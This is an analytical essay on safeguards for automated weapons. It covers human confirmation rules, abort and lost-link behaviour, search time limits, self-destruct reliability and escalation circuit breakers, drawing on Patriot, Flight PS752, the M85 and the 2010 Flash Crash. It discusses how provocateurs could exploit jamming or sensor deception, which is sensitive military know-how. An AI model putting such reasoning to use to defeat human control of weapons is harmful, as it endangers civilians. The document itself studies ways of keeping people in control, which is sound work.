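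An advance order can cover interception because it mainly has to describe what a dangerous object looks like. An advance order for a counterstrike would also have to anticipate who fired and why, which is much harder. It can still save time by settling which weapon to use and which places to avoid, leaving only the final decision.

### Judgement or assent

A person who approves everything adds delay and no protection. Let *c* be the share of false triggers that the person catches, *w* the share of real attacks that the person wrongly refuses, and *L* the added chance that a missile gets through because of the wait. As before, *p* is the probability of a real attack, *F* the harm of a mistaken shot and *M* the harm of a missed attack. Confirmation is then better than firing at once when

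(1 − *p*)*cF* > *p*(*w* + *L*)*M*

For a lone missile, *L* is about 0.04. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and the two harms are equal. A person who catches half of the false triggers is then worth waiting for unless *p* exceeds 91 per cent, but one who catches one in 20 is worth waiting for only if the track is more likely to be false than real.

The evidence on how many errors people catch comes from accidents and surveys. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the general commanding the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's team why crews had shown "absolute trust in automation". In the summer and autumn of 2004, the team read inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it.

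It found that Patriot's culture had emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but training had not covered this. Hawley concluded that the crews had largely done what the Army had taught them.

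The study explains how crews get into the habit of agreeing with Patriot, but it can't show how common that habit is. It started from two engagements that had gone wrong and had no comparison group of crews who had correctly overruled the system. In the other nine engagements, the targets really were ballistic missiles, so a crew that always agreed with Patriot would have been right nine times out of 11, which makes the next false track harder to doubt.

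Long quiet periods make the job even harder. The general described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his later account, Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system". The Army has since taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also warns that operators can trust the system too little and hold it back during a saturation attack.

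In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a survey experiment to measure reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

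People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators more likely to follow AI advice, and that only deeper knowledge would make them less likely to.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. A trained crew would know the task better, but would also be using a machine that is usually right.

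Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

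The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. Both figures are probably too high. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they had AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519), so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

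The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI, had better practice scores and took the survey three years after the public did. Nobody faced a real missile or a night of waiting. The experiment tested whether people follow a wrong prompt, but not whether they fail to act when the machine gives no prompt, as can happen under veto.

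Even so, the cadets' results suggest that people don't merely assent. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, so they were paying attention to its reliability. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible when its errors are ordinary, but it could help a provocateur who has found a rare weakness in one. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that the human check will remain as effective when the classifier improves. Including realistic false tracks in training would let operators practice refusing, and recording how many they catch would give the designer a measured value for *c*.

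### Flight PS752

In January 2020, Iran required its missile crews to get confirmation before firing, but one crew fired without it. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran launched some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied forces. Expecting a counterstrike, the Revolutionary Guards moved mobile air-defence units around Tehran, but the authorities left the airspace there open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran at 6:12 a.m. Less than three minutes later, the crew of a short-range Tor-M1 launcher fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died.

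Iran denied responsibility for three days. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force then said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superior and had "10 seconds to decide".

According to Iran's investigators, the crew had misaligned the launcher by 105 degrees, so an aircraft leaving the airport to the south-east seemed to be approaching from the south-west. Janes (2020) reports that the crew tried to notify a coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the target, but recordings indicated that the message never arrived. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have recognised the mistake. OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, quotes an account in which the operator fired at 6:14:41 without receiving a reply. FlightGlobal reported that under Iran's procedures, an operator who can't reach the centre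 and receives no fire command is "not authorised to fire".

The fullest outside inquiry is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Canada lost 55 citizens, so it was not a neutral party. Its team had classified intelligence but no access to the crash site, the launcher or the crew. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator misidentified the aircraft and fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown.

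The Canadian team rejected Iran's focus on one operator. Iran says the crew misaligned the launcher when they moved it at 4:54. Four airliners then left on similar paths before PS752 departed. Iran said the launcher was on standby for most of that time. The team found this hard to believe during the highest state of alert, and concluded that commanders had very likely missed several chances to notice the error. The misalignment would also have changed only PS752's apparent direction, so the crew could still have had indications of its climb and speed.

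Accounts of the failed link also differ. Iran's commander suggested jamming or a clogged network. The Government of Canada team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, because either the network lacked capacity or the command post had too many messages to handle. The team could not verify that there had been an outage, and observed that an outage should have affected other launchers as well.

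The "10 seconds" also need explaining, because a cruise missile at the example raid's speed would take 48 to 64 seconds to cross the launcher's range, which the Canadian report gives as 12 to 16 km. The operator may have had only ten seconds left if he detected the track late or had already spent time trying to reach the centre, but Iran has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

Iran says in its filing at the International Court of Justice (2025) that its forces shot the aircraft down "in error" during a heightened alert. The case is unlikely to settle the details soon. In March 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether the UN's civil aviation body had jurisdiction, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026).

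Iran's rule correctly required the crew to hold fire if the centre did not reply, but the launcher could fire without approval. A technical lock that required a message from the centre would have enforced the rule and saved the aircraft. It would also have left the launcher useless against a real cruise missile while the link was down.

A simpler safeguard would have been to send each launcher a list of cleared departures in advance. A crew that lost its communications link would then still have had evidence from outside the launcher. Iran's only special precaution for flights leaving the airport was to require military approval before take-off, so the military should have known about PS752. It is not known whether anyone told the crew.

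### When nobody answers

Because a counterstrike can wait and an interception can't, silence should have a different effect in each case.

| Response | Who decides | Time for an answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a ballistic missile | Battery crew, with a veto | Seconds | Fire, if the track meets the standard of evidence |
| Intercept a lone track that flies like an aircraft | Someone with flight plans and other radars | Until the latest safe firing time | Hold, unless a different kind of sensor confirms a missile |
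| Intercept a large raid | Battery crew, approving groups of similar tracks | About 12 s in the example | Fire at the confirmed group and hold on the rest |
| Strike a launch site | A commander outside the battery | As long as the launcher is likely to stay | Do not fire |
| Retaliate more widely | The government | Hours or longer | Do not fire |

If a crew requests confirmation to fire and gets no reply, the silence is little help in judging whether an attack is real. A bomb can destroy a command post, but a false alarm can also flood its network with messages. At the deadline, the crew has only the evidence it had when it made the request. Near an open airport, that evidence must be strong to justify firing without a reply.

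When a counterstrike is being considered, losing contact with commanders also means losing the people most likely to know who fired. Commanders who fear that an attack could cut them off permanently can name deputies in other places and give them separate communication links. People would then still decide whether to fire, as they do in Yarynich's account of Perimeter.

### Whether confirmation is too slow

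Human confirmation can be too slow for intercepting large, fast raids. If one operator must approve each interception in a raid of 16 cruise missiles, about five more missiles get through than with an automatic defence. Adding operators helps only until the attacker adds missiles. For most lone tracks and small groups of drones, though, there is usually enough time for confirmation. Ramos, who opposes removing people from decisions to kill in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air, where there is less clutter. But the skies over Kuwait in 2003 and near Tehran's airport were cluttered.

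A defence can therefore require human confirmation for lone tracks and switch to group approval or veto during a raid. As with hold-fire windows, a rise in the number of tracks shouldn't trigger the switch by itself.

Speed is a much weaker objection to confirming a counterstrike, because waiting risks only the launcher's escape. In the earlier example, waiting cut the chance of destroying a launcher from 60 to 30 per cent. Suppose a mistaken strike would do ten times the harm that the launcher would go on to do, and the person confirming strikes never refuses a justified one. Even if that person catches only half of the false triggers, waiting is worthwhile unless *p* exceeds 94 per cent.

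Software can also shorten the wait without making the decision. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American Maven system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes during the war with Iran, when it used to take hours or days. Faster information doesn't guarantee a better decision, and a commander who receives hundreds of proposed strikes has limited time to review each one, like the operator with 16 missiles. At two minutes each, one person can review 30 in an hour. If the software proposes more than that, the headquarters needs more reviewers or has to leave some launchers alone.

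## Building aborts and time limits into munitions

A person who approves a shot may learn seconds later that it was a mistake. By then, only safeguards that act on the munition in flight can help. Some of these also give an enemy a way to stop a justified shot.

An abort is a command, from a person or the fire-control system, that makes a munition turn away, disarm or destroy itself. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a mine treaty attached to the CCW, defines three other mechanisms that need no command.

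| Mechanism | How it works | How it fails | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Someone sends a command over the control link | Nobody notices the mistake in time, or the command does not arrive | Debris, or an intact munition somewhere else |
| Self-destruction | A timer or sensor sets off the explosive | The timer, igniter or detonator breaks | Fragments |
| Self-neutralisation | A device in the munition makes it inoperable, for example by blocking the fuze | The device sticks or loses power | Intact explosive |
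| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | The part lasts longer than expected | Intact explosive |

Self-destruction requires extra parts to work at the right moment, while self-deactivation only requires a part that the warhead needs to stop working, as batteries reliably do. If only the motor's battery runs out, a drone falls to the ground with a live fuze.

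### How long an abort stays possible

Like a hold-fire window, an abort helps only if new information arrives in time. As a Patriot interceptor flew towards the American F/A-18 in 2003, the Patriot crew still believed the target was a ballistic missile and had no reason to stop the interceptor. The time left for new information to arrive is the flight time minus both the time a person needs to decide and the delay before the command takes effect. The table uses assumed values of 8 seconds for the decision and 2 seconds for the delay.

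| Munition | Flight | Time left for new information |
|---|---|---|
| Fast interceptor, 800 m/s | 5 km, 6 s | None |
| Fast interceptor, 800 m/s | 15 km, 19 s | 9 s |
| Interceptor drone, 100 m/s | 5 km, 50 s | 40 s |
| Attack drone, 30 m/s | 18 km, 600 s | 590 s |

For fast interceptors, 9 seconds is still useful. The defence in the example raid could use its 12 spare seconds, launch at a distant missile, and keep checking for another 9. This would give it 21 seconds to find out that the track was false, without losing any shots. Holding fire for the full 21 seconds would raise the average number of leakers from 0.7 to 3.2.

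Each abort wastes an interceptor, and if the track was real, the defence loses a shot it needed. In the full raid, one mistaken abort leaves 19 useful shots instead of 20 and raises the average number of leakers from 0.7 to 1.1. Crews should therefore abort only for a definite reason, such as a transponder reply, and not because of a doubt they already had when they fired.

Slow munitions leave much more time for an abort than fast ones. Even the fast BrahMos missile that India fired by accident in 2022 flew for almost seven minutes after Pakistani radar first detected it, and nobody stopped it.

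### When the control link is lost

An abort command needs a working link, which an enemy can jam. The designer can choose among five ways for the munition to behave when it has no link.

| Without a link, the munition | If the target was real | If the launch was a mistake | What jamming achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | It can still hit | Nobody can stop it | It removes the abort |
| Returns | The target escapes, but the munition may be reusable | No harm, if it finds its way | It sends an armed munition back over its own side and may reveal the launch site |
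| Circles | The attack resumes if the link comes back | People gain time to find the mistake | It holds the munition in place until the fuel runs out |
| Crashes at a chosen spot | The munition is lost | Anyone at that spot is in danger | It destroys a munition without a shot |
| Disarms | The munition is lost | Falling wreckage, but no explosion | The same, and the enemy may recover it |

Interceptors that disarm when they lose their link can let many more attackers through. Suppose the defence in the earlier example uses interceptor drones against 60 slow attack drones. It has 72 shots, and about three attackers get through. If jamming breaks the link to half of the interceptors and those disarm, the average chance of a hit per shot falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The 72 shots then hit about 29 attackers, and 31 get through.

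An interceptor that continues loses only the protection of the abort, which for a fast interceptor is a few seconds of extra checking. A fast interceptor should therefore normally continue against a target that met the standard of evidence at launch, as long as it stays inside its geofence.

A munition fired at a launch site should disarm if it loses its communications link. Because it flies for minutes, an abort can catch many more mistakes than it could on a shorter flight. If the munition continued without a link, a provocateur who wanted the strike to go ahead would have good reason to jam the link. The only risk of disarming is that the launcher escapes. Directive 3000.09 also supports disarming, since it requires an engagement that overruns to stop or get operator input, and a munition without a link can only stop.

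Briefly losing the link to the operator doesn't have to end a mission. A drone with ten minutes of flight left can circle for 30 seconds while the link recovers, but a fast interceptor would have reached its target by then. The best response to a lost link can also change during the flight. If a person hasn't yet approved a particular target, the munition should stop searching. Continuing is easier to defend in the last few seconds before it hits an approved target, because an operator could hardly have intervened anyway.

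A designer can also reverse the abort, so that the munition continues its attack only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. Jamming then stops the attack, as it does under a confirmation rule. Abort and permission signals both need authentication, or an enemy could forge them.

### How long a munition may search

Time limits matter most for loitering munitions, drones that search an area for a target and then dive into it. The expected number of wrong targets is

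*W* = *vstkm*

where *v* is the munition's speed, *s* is the width of the strip it searches, *t* is the time it spends searching, *k* is the number of look-alike objects per unit of area and *m* is the share of them that it misidentifies.

A munition that flies at 30 metres per second and searches a strip 500 metres wide covers 27 square kilometres in 30 minutes. If there is one look-alike for every 2 square kilometres, it passes an average of 13.5 of them. If it misidentifies 2 per cent of these as targets, the expected number of wrong targets is 0.27. A limit of 15 minutes halves this to about 0.14, but also halves the area searched.

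Most loitering munitions can strike only once. If this one finds no real target, it has a 24 per cent chance of striking a harmless look-alike in 30 minutes and a 13 per cent chance in 15. Twenty of them, each searching different ground for 30 minutes, would strike nearly five look-alikes on average.

If real targets were spread evenly, a time limit would reduce right and wrong strikes by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would not improve. Better identification would improve it. Cutting the misidentification rate from 2 to 1 per cent reduces wrong strikes as much as halving the time limit, and the munition can still search the whole area.

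Time limits are more useful when targeting information goes out of date. Suppose a commander sends a munition after a launcher that a radar has just located. The chance of finding the launcher is high at first and falls as it drives away, while the number of look-alikes stays the same.

| Minutes of search | Chance of finding the launcher | Chance of striking a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 40% | 9% |
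| 10–20 | 15% | 9% |
| 20–30 | 5% | 9% |

Each row applies to munitions that are still searching when the period begins, and the first column of chances is invented. The search should end after 20 minutes if hitting a look-alike is as harmful as letting the launcher escape, and after 10 minutes if hitting a look-alike is twice as harmful.

A time limit also helps when a provocateur has placed an object that the software always mistakes for a target, because the munition is less likely to find it. If the object could be anywhere in a district of 54 square kilometres, a 30-minute search has a 50 per cent chance of passing over it, and a 15-minute search has a 25 per cent chance. Keeping the munition over a small area reduces the risk more, unless the provocateur knows which area.

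The arithmetic assumes that the munition looks at each object once. If it circles over the same ground, the added risk depends on why it makes mistakes. Poor images may cause a new error on each pass. If the cause is an object's shape, as with a lorry that resembles a launcher, the munition will misidentify the object on every pass or on none, so further passes add little risk.

A time limit can also back up a geofence when satellite navigation fails. A drone flying at 30 metres per second needs 667 seconds to reach a border 20 km away, so a limit of 660 seconds prevents it from crossing in still air. A tailwind of 10 metres per second reduces the safe limit to 500 seconds. A 60-second limit on an interceptor drone flying at 100 metres per second keeps it within 6 km of its launcher, so if it misses its target, it can't pursue another one beyond that distance.

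The battery has often limited small drones to short flights, but that limit is becoming less dependable. Airforce Technology's *Disruptor Loitering Munition, US* (2026) lists an American munition with more than 14 hours' endurance and a range of up to 1,400 km, figures that presumably come from the maker. They imply a speed of about 28 metres per second, close to the one in the example. At the example's rates, 14 hours of searching would cover 756 square kilometres and produce an expected 7.6 wrong targets. A munition that found no real target would almost certainly strike a harmless one. It would spend part of the flight reaching the area, and a person might be choosing the targets, but a munition with such endurance needs a limit that someone sets for each mission.

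The munition must not be able to extend its own time limit. The December 2025 draft from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would cover this, since it would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

### Rules for mines since 1907

Mines were the first weapons that chose their moment to explode without a person, and governments began to require time limits for them more than a century ago. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, whose text the US State Department publishes, set three conditions:

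- a drifting contact mine had to become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it
- an anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose
- a torpedo had to become harmless once it missed

The same events matter for a drone, which can lose its link, leave its permitted area or miss its target. But the one-hour limit for a drifting mine would be too long for a drone. In an hour, a mine in a current of 1 metre per second drifts 3.6 km, while a drone at 30 metres per second flies 108 km. Keeping the drone within 3.6 km would require a limit of two minutes.

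The convention had large loopholes. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every belligerent had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

The 1996 protocol on land mines was more exact. When artillery or aircraft scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all become active, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. If no more self-destruct after the first 30 days, the other 990 will no longer work but will still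 contain explosive that somebody has to clear.

These standards cover design and construction, so a mine that meets them can still perform worse in the field. The protocol allowed states to delay compliance for up to nine years, and it exempts hand-laid mines inside fenced, marked and guarded areas. It sets no figures for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires them to self-destruct or self-neutralise only "to the extent feasible".

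A lesser-known rule on landmines would suit drones well. It prohibits self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine, if that device can still work after the mine has stopped working. People are just as likely to pick up a crashed drone.

### The M85 in southern Lebanon

The best evidence on how self-destruction performs in war concerns the M85, an Israeli submunition about the size of a small drinks can. An artillery shell releases 49 of them above the target. Each should explode when it hits the ground. If it doesn't, a burning delay should set it off 15 seconds after it arms, which is usually five to seven seconds after impact.

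Makers and armies claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of M85 submunitions failed to explode, and British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. Israel fired them into southern Lebanon in 2006. For *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined strike sites there and used the empty casings and base parts they found to work out how many shells had landed.

| Site | Submunitions fired | Duds | Failure rate |
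|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of the 392 were duds, or about 11 per cent, whereas the claimed rate would have produced at most four. These figures leave out shells that opened too low or not at all. At the third site, three such shells left another 43 duds.

King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. Clearance teams reported sites because they found duds there, so a site where everything exploded would not have been listed. But this bias can't explain the gap. If 1 per cent of submunitions failed independently, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel also made an older version without self-destruction, and mistaking its duds for those of the newer version could have inflated the rate. King and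 colleagues photographed the duds to tell the two versions apart.

Two of the three authors came from organisations that clear explosives, and one of those, Norwegian People's Aid, campaigns against cluster munitions. The third was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, which had tested the M85 and reported a low failure rate.

Those tests help explain what went wrong. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 of the submunitions at flat, hard gravel, and 104 (1.1 per cent) failed. The main fuze worked so well on that surface that the self-destruct mechanism was tested only 35 times. It worked 26 times, or 74 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 86 per cent.

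The other 95 duds had never fully armed, and the back-up mechanism can't work until the submunition arms. It also uses the same detonator as the main fuze, so a bad detonator makes both fail. Without the back-up there would have been 130 duds instead of 104, so it prevented only a fifth of the failures. Soft ground or olive branches would have made the main fuze fail more often, and more submunitions would have depended on the back-up. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had fully armed, so both their main fuze and their back-up had failed.

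### Back-ups that fail separately

The dispute over the M85 has returned. Lithuania has withdrawn from the treaty that bans cluster munitions, and supporters of such moves say that newer self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger to civilians. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re-release* (2025) rejects this and argues that no new cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It gives no field measurements of the newer mechanisms, so their failure rate in war remains uncertain, and after the M85, a maker's test results are not enough to establish it.

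The notice's stronger point is that the number of duds grows with the number of warheads. At a 10 per cent failure rate, 500 missiles leave 50 duds if each carries one warhead, and 47,500 if each carries 950 submunitions. Designers of cheap drones face the same problem, because a failure rate that is tolerable for ten interceptors may not be tolerable for 10,000.

A drone has the same weakness as the M85's shared detonator if its time limit runs on the computer that flies it and picks its targets. If that computer freezes or an enemy alters its software, the time limit may fail too. A separate timer that cuts power to the fuze would still work, and a fuze battery that can't outlast the mission would provide a backup if that timer failed.

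Separate mechanisms are also easier to check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one munition in 1,000 stays live, engineers would need to test a single mechanism about 3,000 times without a failure. Two independent mechanisms, one failing at most once in ten times and the other at most once in 100, give the same combined rate, and engineers could check them in about 30 and 300 trials. To test the back-up, they have to disable the main system first. The ICRC wants any treaty on autonomous weapons to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", which for the M85 would have meant testing in mud and trees as well as on gravel.

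The December draft's clause on deactivation and self-destruction sets no maximum failure rate or time limit, although the mine protocol under the same convention sets both. Because the clause joins its options with "and/or", a weapon whose only safeguard was an abort command would also comply, even though a jammer can block that command. A strike munition needs at least one mechanism that ends its mission without a communications link.

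## Adding circuit breakers that halt automatic fire

An abort stops one munition, but software that has misread a situation may launch another a minute later. A circuit breaker halts some kinds of automatic fire once they pass set limits. It can't prevent the first mistaken shot, but it is meant to keep that mistake from turning into a flash war, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes as a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop.

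Such a spiral grows only if each shot draws more than one shot in reply, on average. If it draws *R*, the total after *n* rounds of replies is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ⁿ = (*R*ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (*R* − 1)

If each shot draws two replies and rounds are a minute apart, one mistaken shot becomes 63 shots after five minutes and 2,047 after ten, provided ammunition lasts. If each shot draws an average of half a reply, the expected total never exceeds two. Interceptions don't add to the escalation unless somebody mistakes an interceptor for an attack, so the circuit breaker should apply to counterstrikes.

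The spiral also continues only if both sides keep firing. Suppose only one side has a breaker, which stops its automatic fire after four launches, including the mistaken first shot. That shot draws two replies. The side answers with its three remaining launches, which draw six more replies. The exchange ends after three minutes and 12 shots, four fired by the side with the breaker and eight by the other. Without the breaker, there would have been 15 shots by then and 2,047 by the tenth minute. This assumes that the other side's software fires only in reply. The breaker would not stop the other side's commanders if they wanted a war anyway.

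### The Flash Crash of 2010

The idea of a circuit breaker comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program followed a simple rule, aiming to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, absorbed these sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth because few other buyers were left.

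At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices steadied and then began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51. The pause therefore worked without removing one of the main causes of the fall.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders, but the company had an interest in praising its own safeguard. FIA, a futures industry association, reported a less complete recovery, in which the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before. CME's explanation is still plausible, and it resembles the case for a hold-fire window, because both depend on something useful arriving during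 the pause. Between two armed forces, that would have to be new evidence or a message from the other side. India took 48 hours to confirm that it had fired the BrahMos by accident, so a military breaker shouldn't restart automatic fire on a timer.

The five-second pause covered only one product, and a second crisis was starting in individual shares. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, approved halts for single shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Exchanges later adopted limit-up/limit-down, a system that can also pause trading in a single share.

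### The halts of 24 August 2015

Five years later, trading halts added to the disruption when American share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015. Safeguards against a crash delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds. These funds are baskets of investments that trade like shares, and traders price them by looking at what they hold. With many of those prices missing, some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

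The falls then set off more halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three per affected product. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that SEC staff blamed opening procedures and trading rules for adding to the turmoil. These were not the only cause, since one large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung violently even though all of those shares had opened on schedule, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

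A halt in one part of a connected system can deprive other parts of information they need. If a breaker cut off a battery's radar feed along with its launchers, neighbouring batteries would lose tracks during a raid. The repeated halts also suggest that restarting automatically does little good while the original problem remains.

### A breaker agreed between states

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton (an American infantry commander, a mathematician and a former bond trader) propose a military version of stock market circuit breakers in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. States would first agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. Treaties would then require a breaker in all military AI systems. If the metric rose too fast, the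 breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and by the software that advises commanders. Sensors would keep running, so commanders would not suffer the loss of information that hurt traders in August 2015.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on military and other uses of AI, had a narrower idea. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, it suggested that the United States, Russia and China could build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. These would prevent automated escalation in specific scenarios unless a person intervened, and the use of nuclear weapons would be one such scenario. According to Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, a group of arms control experts had urged tripwires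 on the commission the previous November. The commission also recommended:

- talks with Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis
- common standards with allies for developing and testing autonomous weapons
- research into ways of verifying future agreements

A tripwire is easier to build than the circuit breaker Brown and colleagues propose, because it blocks a particular act, such as an automatic strike on a command centre. The software only has to check its own next action, rather than measure the whole conflict as the breaker requires.

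That measurement is hard to define. Front lines and troop numbers change over days, while a flash war might last minutes. Counting launches would be quicker, but no fixed threshold suits every border. Russia launched an average of 214 long-range drones a day at Ukraine in November 2026. A threshold of 50 a day would have tripped the breaker constantly there, while one of 500 would permit a devastating surprise attack on a country at peace. The share-price rule avoids this problem by measuring change instead of level. An attacker could get around such a rule by increasing fire gradually. An increase of 10 per cent a day would double the number of launches in just over a week.

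Enforcement is harder still. An exchange can halt trading because all trades pass through its computers. Brown and colleagues concede that war has no such central authority, and cite the treaty body that oversees the chemical weapons ban as a precedent for cooperation. But that body's inspectors look for physical stocks and equipment rather than software. NSCAI judged that states could not prove what their weapons' software can do without giving foreign inspectors access to the code at short notice, which they are unlikely to accept. Missile strikes also cannot be cancelled afterwards, as an exchange can do with mistaken trades.

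An aggressor could also exploit the breaker by seizing a town in an hour, tripping the breaker with a burst of fire, and holding the town while the defender's offensive systems were paused. Or it could keep its aggression just below the threshold. In response, Brown and colleagues propose a metric that captures subtler aggression and an exception for proportionate defence. The exception is a problem because both sides in a flash war would believe they were defending themselves. Brown and colleagues accept that the breaker may cause short-term defeats in order to avoid a wider war. A government that expected to lose territory this way would probably refuse to sign.

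The politics are also discouraging. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

This does not rule out modest pledges. NSCAI thought promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would help even without verification, because a state that believes its rivals have not automated their launches has less reason to automate its own.

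### A breaker for one state

A state can limit its own automatic fire without waiting for other states. A tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution offers some support for acting alone. Breaking Defense reports that the participating experts thought new safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels were worth adopting even if China refused or broke them. Those rules covered collision avoidance, not circuit breakers, but a breaker can also work when only one side adopts it, because halting one side's replies can end a spiral, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

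Suppose a state allows at most four automatic cross-border launches an hour. Before each one, the breaker works through these steps:

1. If the breaker has already tripped, refuse the launch and pass the request to a person.
2. If two different kinds of sensor disagree about the attack that the launch would answer, trip and refuse.
3. If the force has already made four such launches in the last 60 minutes, trip and refuse.
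4. Otherwise, add the launch to the count and then allow it.

A tripped breaker stays tripped until a named person outside the battery examines the evidence and resets it. Until then, commanders can still approve strikes one at a time. None of this applies to launches against incoming missiles or drones.

Halting fire when the sensors disagree can stop even the first launch, unless a provocateur has deceived both sensors. In that case, the trigger based on the count limits the number of wrong strikes.

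The right cap depends on how likely a provocation is. Suppose a provocateur deceives both sensors with 12 false launch points in an hour. In a separate, real attack, eight launchers fire. As in the earlier example, an automatic counterstrike destroys a launcher 60 per cent of the time, and one that a person has confirmed does so 30 per cent of the time. The person rejects every false target.

| Automatic launches allowed per hour | Wrong strikes in the provocation | Launchers destroyed in the real attack |
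|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| No cap | 12 | 4.8 |

Up to eight, each additional launch the cap allows destroys 0.3 more launchers in the real attack and causes one more wrong strike in the provocation. A cap of zero is a confirmation rule, and it is the right setting for a peaceful border, where a single wrong strike could start a war. A cap of four an hour makes sense only where two armies are already exchanging fire and commanders have decided to allow some automatic counterstrikes. A cap above eight destroys no more launchers in this attack and could allow more wrong strikes.

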